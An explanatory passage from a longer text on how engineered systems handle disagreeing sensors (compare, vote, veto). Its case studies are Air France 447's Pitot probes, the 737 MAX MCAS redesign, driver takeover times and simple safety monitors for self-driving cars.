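A screening panel can take another day over a disputed mammogram. A pilot or driver may have only seconds, and the vehicle keeps moving in the meantime. Engineers therefore often build the response to a disagreement into the machine itself. They have three main ways of doing this:

- **Compare and shut down.** Two channels, each with its own sensor or computer, do the same job. If their outputs differ too much, the machine switches the function off.
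- **Vote.** Three or more channels do the same job, and the machine uses the majority or middle value.
- **Veto.** A simple checker tests the output of a complex system against fixed limits and stops the system if it exceeds them.

Comparing two channels can show that one is faulty, but not which one. If two sensors read 5 and 25 degrees, the gap is 20 degrees whichever sensor has failed. If a third sensor also read 5 degrees, a majority vote would correctly reject the 25-degree reading, unless two sensors had failed in the same way. For example, if two were stuck at 25 degrees, the vote would reject the only good reading.

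Comparing two channels is therefore enough only when the machine can safely do without the function. The Gothenburg railway signals could turn red when the channels disagreed, but an aircraft in cruise has to keep flying.

### Air France 447: three probes with a shared weakness

On 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. The *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), by the French accident investigation agency BEA, describes the aircraft's speed sensors. Three Pitot probes, tubes that measure the pressure of the oncoming air, each supplied a separate computer that calculated the speed. The flight-control computers normally used the middle of the three speeds. If one speed differed too much from the others, the flight-control computers dropped it and averaged the remaining two. If those also differed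 too much, they rejected both and changed to a control mode with less protection against stalling.

These rules handle one bad probe well, but ice crystals can block several at once. In BEA's example of a blocked probe, the indicated speed falls from 272 knots to 97. Applied to three probes, those figures give these results:

| Blocked probes | Readings (knots) | Middle value |
|---|---|---|
| None | 272, 272, 272 | 272 |
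| One | 97, 272, 272 | 272 |
| Two | 97, 97, 272 | 97 |
| Three | 97, 97, 97 | 97 |

If two probes are blocked, the vote selects the wrong speed, and if all three are blocked, there is no disagreement to detect. As a further safeguard, the A330's computers changed control mode if the voted speed fell by more than 30 knots in one second, which is a sign of a measurement fault even when the three probes agree.

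On flight 447, the aircraft did detect the problem. The measured speeds became inconsistent, and the autopilot disconnected. The speed on the left display was wrong for 29 seconds, and the speed on the right for at most 61. But the crew lost control before they understood what had happened:

| Time after the autopilot disconnected | Event |
|---|---|
| About 4 seconds | The pilot's nose-up inputs set off a brief stall warning |
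| About 10 seconds | Both pilots mention the loss of speed readings |
| 46 seconds | The stall warning starts again and then sounds for 54 seconds |
| About 90 seconds | The captain returns from a rest break |
| 4 minutes 23 seconds | The aircraft hits the sea |

The crew were supposed to keep the aircraft steady, recognise the loss of speed readings and, if necessary, set the pitch and engine thrust to safe values. They could do this without knowing which probe was right. But neither copilot called for the procedure for unreliable airspeed, and neither had practised it in flight at high altitude.

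The pilots got no message that the measured speeds disagreed. Instead, the screen listed consequences, such as the loss of automatic thrust. It also showed a maximum speed but no minimum, which could suggest that the danger was flying too fast. An altitude alert sounded for 34 of the first 46 seconds. The flight director, which shows pilots how to steer, disappeared and returned several times, and sometimes directed them to raise the nose. The stall warning stopped whenever all three measured speeds fell below 60 knots, even if the aircraft was still stalling, because the computers then treated the sensor readings the warning relied on as invalid.

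One of the pilots also switched the right-hand display to another speed source just before its original source recovered, so the wrong reading lasted longer.

The BEA studied other cases in which Airbus crews lost their speed readings in cruise. Almost all the crews who heard a stall warning thought it irrelevant, so flight 447's crew were not unusual in distrusting it. The accident shows that calling a human is a weak safeguard when the same fault disables the automation and deprives the human of the information needed to respond, as the probe failure did here. The autopilot had disconnected, so the accident doesn't show that it would have done better than the pilots.

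Airbus and Air France already knew about the icing problem and had begun to replace this model of probe. The first aircraft had received new probes two days before the accident. The old probes performed better than the certification standards required, but three probes that meet the same standard can still fail in the same weather.

### The 737 MAX: two sensors but no comparison

The Boeing 737 MAX has two angle-of-attack sensors, small vanes that measure the angle between the aircraft and the oncoming air. In the original design, flight-control software called MCAS relied on the reading from only one vane. When that reading was high, MCAS moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down. MCAS was meant to make the controls feel heavy enough near a stall or in a tight turn.

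Lion Air flight 610 crashed in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. Both aircraft were 737 MAXs, and on both flights false angle-of-attack readings had set off MCAS. According to *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the readings from the left and right vanes differed by about 20 degrees on the Lion Air flight and 59 degrees on the Ethiopian one. Software that compared the two readings could easily have detected the fault.

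The sensor circuit's own checks could not catch the error because they look for electrical faults, according to a review of the aircraft by the US aviation regulator, FAA (2020). Lion Air's vane had no electrical fault, but a repair had left it miscalibrated, so the aircraft labelled its wrong readings "valid". A cockpit message was also supposed to alert pilots when the vanes' readings differed, but it worked only if the airline had chosen an optional gauge.

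Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise an unwanted MCAS command and counter it immediately. To test this, its engineers moved the tail in a simulator as MCAS would, but they didn't simulate the failed vane that might cause the movement. The test pilots therefore didn't experience the other effects of the false signal, such as conflicting speed and altitude readings and a control column that shook to warn of a stall.

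Three crews faced the real fault, and the NTSB found that none of them responded as Boeing had assumed:

- On the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight, the crew switched off the motor that moves the tail. They switched it on again, found that the problem returned, and switched it off for the rest of the flight. They landed safely.
- The next Lion Air crew countered MCAS commands more than 20 times in about six minutes, but did not fully counter the last few.
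- The Ethiopian crew apparently switched the motor off, but the tail was still pushing the nose down, and they had to keep pulling on the control column. The motor was apparently on again shortly before the crash, and MCAS gave another command.

After the first crash, the FAA took the earlier safe landing as a sign that an average crew could solve the problem with existing procedures, but one success was weak evidence for that. A designer who relies on human supervisors needs to know how often a range of crews would succeed with all the alarms that the fault would set off.

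### Shutting the function down

In the redesigned 737 MAX, the flight-control computer compares the vanes before it lets MCAS act:

1. It receives a reading from each vane.
2. If they differ by more than 5.5 degrees for a set time, it disables MCAS and a related trim function for the rest of the flight.
3. Otherwise, it takes the middle of three numbers, the two current readings and its own previous result, and gives that value to MCAS.

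If the vanes read 4 and 7 degrees and the previous result was 5, the computer uses 5. The previous result acts as a third vote, which reduces the effect of a vane whose reading swings back and forth by a few degrees.

Boeing chose 5.5 degrees to allow for sensor tolerances and for normal differences in airflow on the two sides of the nose. Lowering the limit would involve the same trade-off as lowering the Tesla's steering threshold.

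The computer doesn't have to identify which vane is wrong, because the aircraft can fly without MCAS. The pilots see a warning light but don't need to do anything in response. The FAA required that safe flight after any foreseeable failure of this system not depend on how quickly the crew carry out a procedure. Even if MCAS acts on a false reading, it can now give only one command per event, and the pilots can always overcome it with the control column.

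The comparison would not detect an error if both vanes stuck at the same wrong angle, because their readings would agree. If the electrical checks find that one vane has failed, MCAS keeps running on the other alone, with nothing to compare it against. The FAA accepted this because it considers a second independent failure on the same flight extremely improbable, and because MCAS could then move the tail by no more than 2.5 degrees.

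Boeing also added a comparison between the aircraft's two flight-control computers. The standby computer uses the operating computer's data to recalculate each command to the tail. If their results differ for a total of one second, the system blocks the faulty command. Because both calculations use the same data, this comparison can detect a computer fault but not a false sensor reading.

Sharing data also helps prevent false alarms. During test flights, a warning light came on because the two computers had received slightly different inputs. Boeing corrected the software. To prevent false alarms in a related monitor, it also had the standby computer use one of the operating computer's commands. A faulty command from the operating computer could then cause an error in the standby computer, so Boeing added another monitor to check that command.

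### Working out which sensor failed

Comparing the vanes alone can't show which one is faulty, but knowing how a vane should behave sometimes can. Boeing's *Key 737 MAX upgrade to ease pilot workload* (2026) describes five monitors that use such knowledge. Each vane should briefly swing to a high angle as the aircraft lifts off, then settle near zero once the aircraft has gained speed. If a bird hits a vane, the vane can jump to a very high angle and lose the current that heats it.

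If a vane doesn't behave as expected, the software blocks its data or substitutes a default value. It also shows the pilots an "AOA FAIL" message indicating whether the fault is in the left or right vane. Pilots currently have to work through a long checklist for such a fault. The message is a simple example of an alarm that comes with a useful reason, which the crew of flight 447 did not get.

FlightGlobal reports that the European Union Aviation Safety Agency saw no formal requirement for a third sensor and considered the revised design more robust, even with two. The agency also acknowledged that the aircraft might lose some of the related trim function.

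Most of the evidence of how well the monitors work comes from Boeing. Its engineers searched several million flight records and concluded that the monitors would have caught every vane failure they found. Test pilots also introduced simulated failures in flight, and the monitors detected them. These are good signs, but Boeing doesn't report how often the monitors would reject a healthy vane. The past failures may also have guided the design, which would make them a weaker test than new failures.

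The new sensor system will arrive first on a new model, the 737-10. Boeing's *737-10 completes final certification flight* (2026) reports that the planned test flights, which covered the system, ended in July 2026. FAA's *Implementation of Required Safety Enhancements on Boeing 737 MAX Airplanes* (2025) describes a US law under which every 737 MAX in operation must have this system or an equivalent starting three years after the 737-10 is certified.

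### A driver has less time than a pilot

The test of the Tesla prototype counted an alarm as correct if it came within the five seconds before a disengagement. A car travelling at 108 km/h covers 150 metres in that time.

Raising the alarm takes some of that time. If the two systems differ by a steady five degrees, the total takes about 0.7 seconds to pass the threshold, and the display adds at most 0.2 seconds. If the disagreement begins five seconds before the car reaches a hazard, the driver has about 4.1 seconds left after the alarm. A driver who needs three seconds to look up, find the problem and steer has 1.1 seconds to spare, or 33 metres. One who needs six seconds gets the alarm too late. These response times are invented, but they show why the average response time isn't enough to judge a warning, since a system can give most drivers enough time and still fail the distracted drivers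 who most need it.

Taking over also requires understanding the situation, not just taking hold of the controls. On flight 447, the pilot took control almost at once, but the crew took about ten seconds to mention the speed readings. A car at 108 km/h would travel 300 metres in that time. Drivers may need less time because they can usually see the hazard through the windscreen, while the pilots were flying at night without reliable speed readings. But most drivers, unlike pilots, don't train for emergencies or work in pairs.

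Drivers don't always learn why the car has returned control to them. Some of the Tesla users interviewed by Nordhoff and De Winter described disengagements they couldn't explain. A driver in that position has to take over without knowing whether to brake, steer or carry on as before.

### A simple checker with a veto

The alternative is for the car to bring itself to a safe state. In *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation*, Koopman and Wagner (2016) propose pairing a learned driving system with a monitor that contains no machine learning. The monitor shuts down the learned system if that system's outputs or the vehicle's state leave a set safe range. The monitor is responsible for all the safety requirements, though a mistake by the learned system that stays within the range may still make the car drive badly.

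Unlike the second system in arguing machines, a monitor doesn't have to do the whole task. A monitor that enforces a speed limit needs only the speed and the limit, so engineers can write it as conventional software and test it thoroughly. A monitor also avoids the problem that arises when two steering systems produce different but equally safe paths, since both paths can lie within the safe range.

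After a shutdown, something still has to drive the car. Koopman and Wagner argue that a driver who has stopped paying attention can't be the fallback, and propose a "safing mission" in which a simpler system pulls over or stops in the lane. This system can be much cheaper than a second full driving system because it has to work for only a few seconds, which leaves little time for another part to fail.

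They report significant success with the monitor and describe a case from actual use, in which it shut down an unmanned military vehicle for overspeed. But they publish no counts of dangerous situations caught or missed, and an overspeed check is among the easiest to define. Keeping a safe distance from a pedestrian is harder, because the pedestrian has to be detected first. If the monitor relies on the same camera software as the driving system, both will miss any pedestrian that the software misses.

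A separate sensor can close that gap, but the designer then has to decide what the car does when the sensors disagree. Suppose a camera channel and a radar channel each miss one obstacle in 1,000, each report an obstacle that isn't there once every 1,000 hours, and fail independently.

| Rule | Missed obstacles | Needless braking |
|---|---|---|
| Brake if either channel reports an obstacle | 1 in 1,000,000 | About once in 500 hours |
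| Brake only if both channels report one | About 1 in 500 | Almost never |

Neither rule involves calling the driver. Braking when either system reports an obstacle leads to far fewer missed obstacles but doubles the false alarms. A false alarm here makes the car brake, rather than just showing a red light on a screen, and that braking can itself cause a crash.

Tesla drivers have experienced something similar with a single type of sensor. Some of those interviewed by Nordhoff and De Winter described "phantom braking", in which the car slows suddenly for no apparent reason, and some stopped using the system for a while because of it. The researchers associate the braking with Tesla's move from radar to cameras alone, though interviews can't show that removing the radar caused it. They also warn that it may increase rear-end collisions, so stopping is not automatically safe.

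### How much driving would prove it

A manufacturer can disable a sensor on a test track to show that the backup works, but showing that the whole car is safe enough takes far more driving. Koopman and Wagner use New York's 13,437 licensed taxis as an example. The taxis cover about 941 million miles a year, and in 2015 they had seven crashes that caused death or serious injury, which is one per 134 million miles.

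If crashes occur at random at a constant rate *r* per mile, the chance of driving *m* miles without one is

exp( −*r* × *m* ).

A driverless fleet would have to drive about 401 million miles without a serious crash to show with 95% confidence that it is at least as safe as the taxis. At the taxis' crash rate, the chance of driving that far without a serious crash is about 5%. For 99% confidence, the fleet would have to drive 617 million miles without one.

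A fleet as large as New York's could cover 401 million miles in about five months, but a few dozen test cars would take more than a century at the same annual mileage. Koopman and Wagner call even these distances optimistic, because they depend on the assumptions that the test driving is representative and that crashes are independent. A single serious crash would also lengthen the test.
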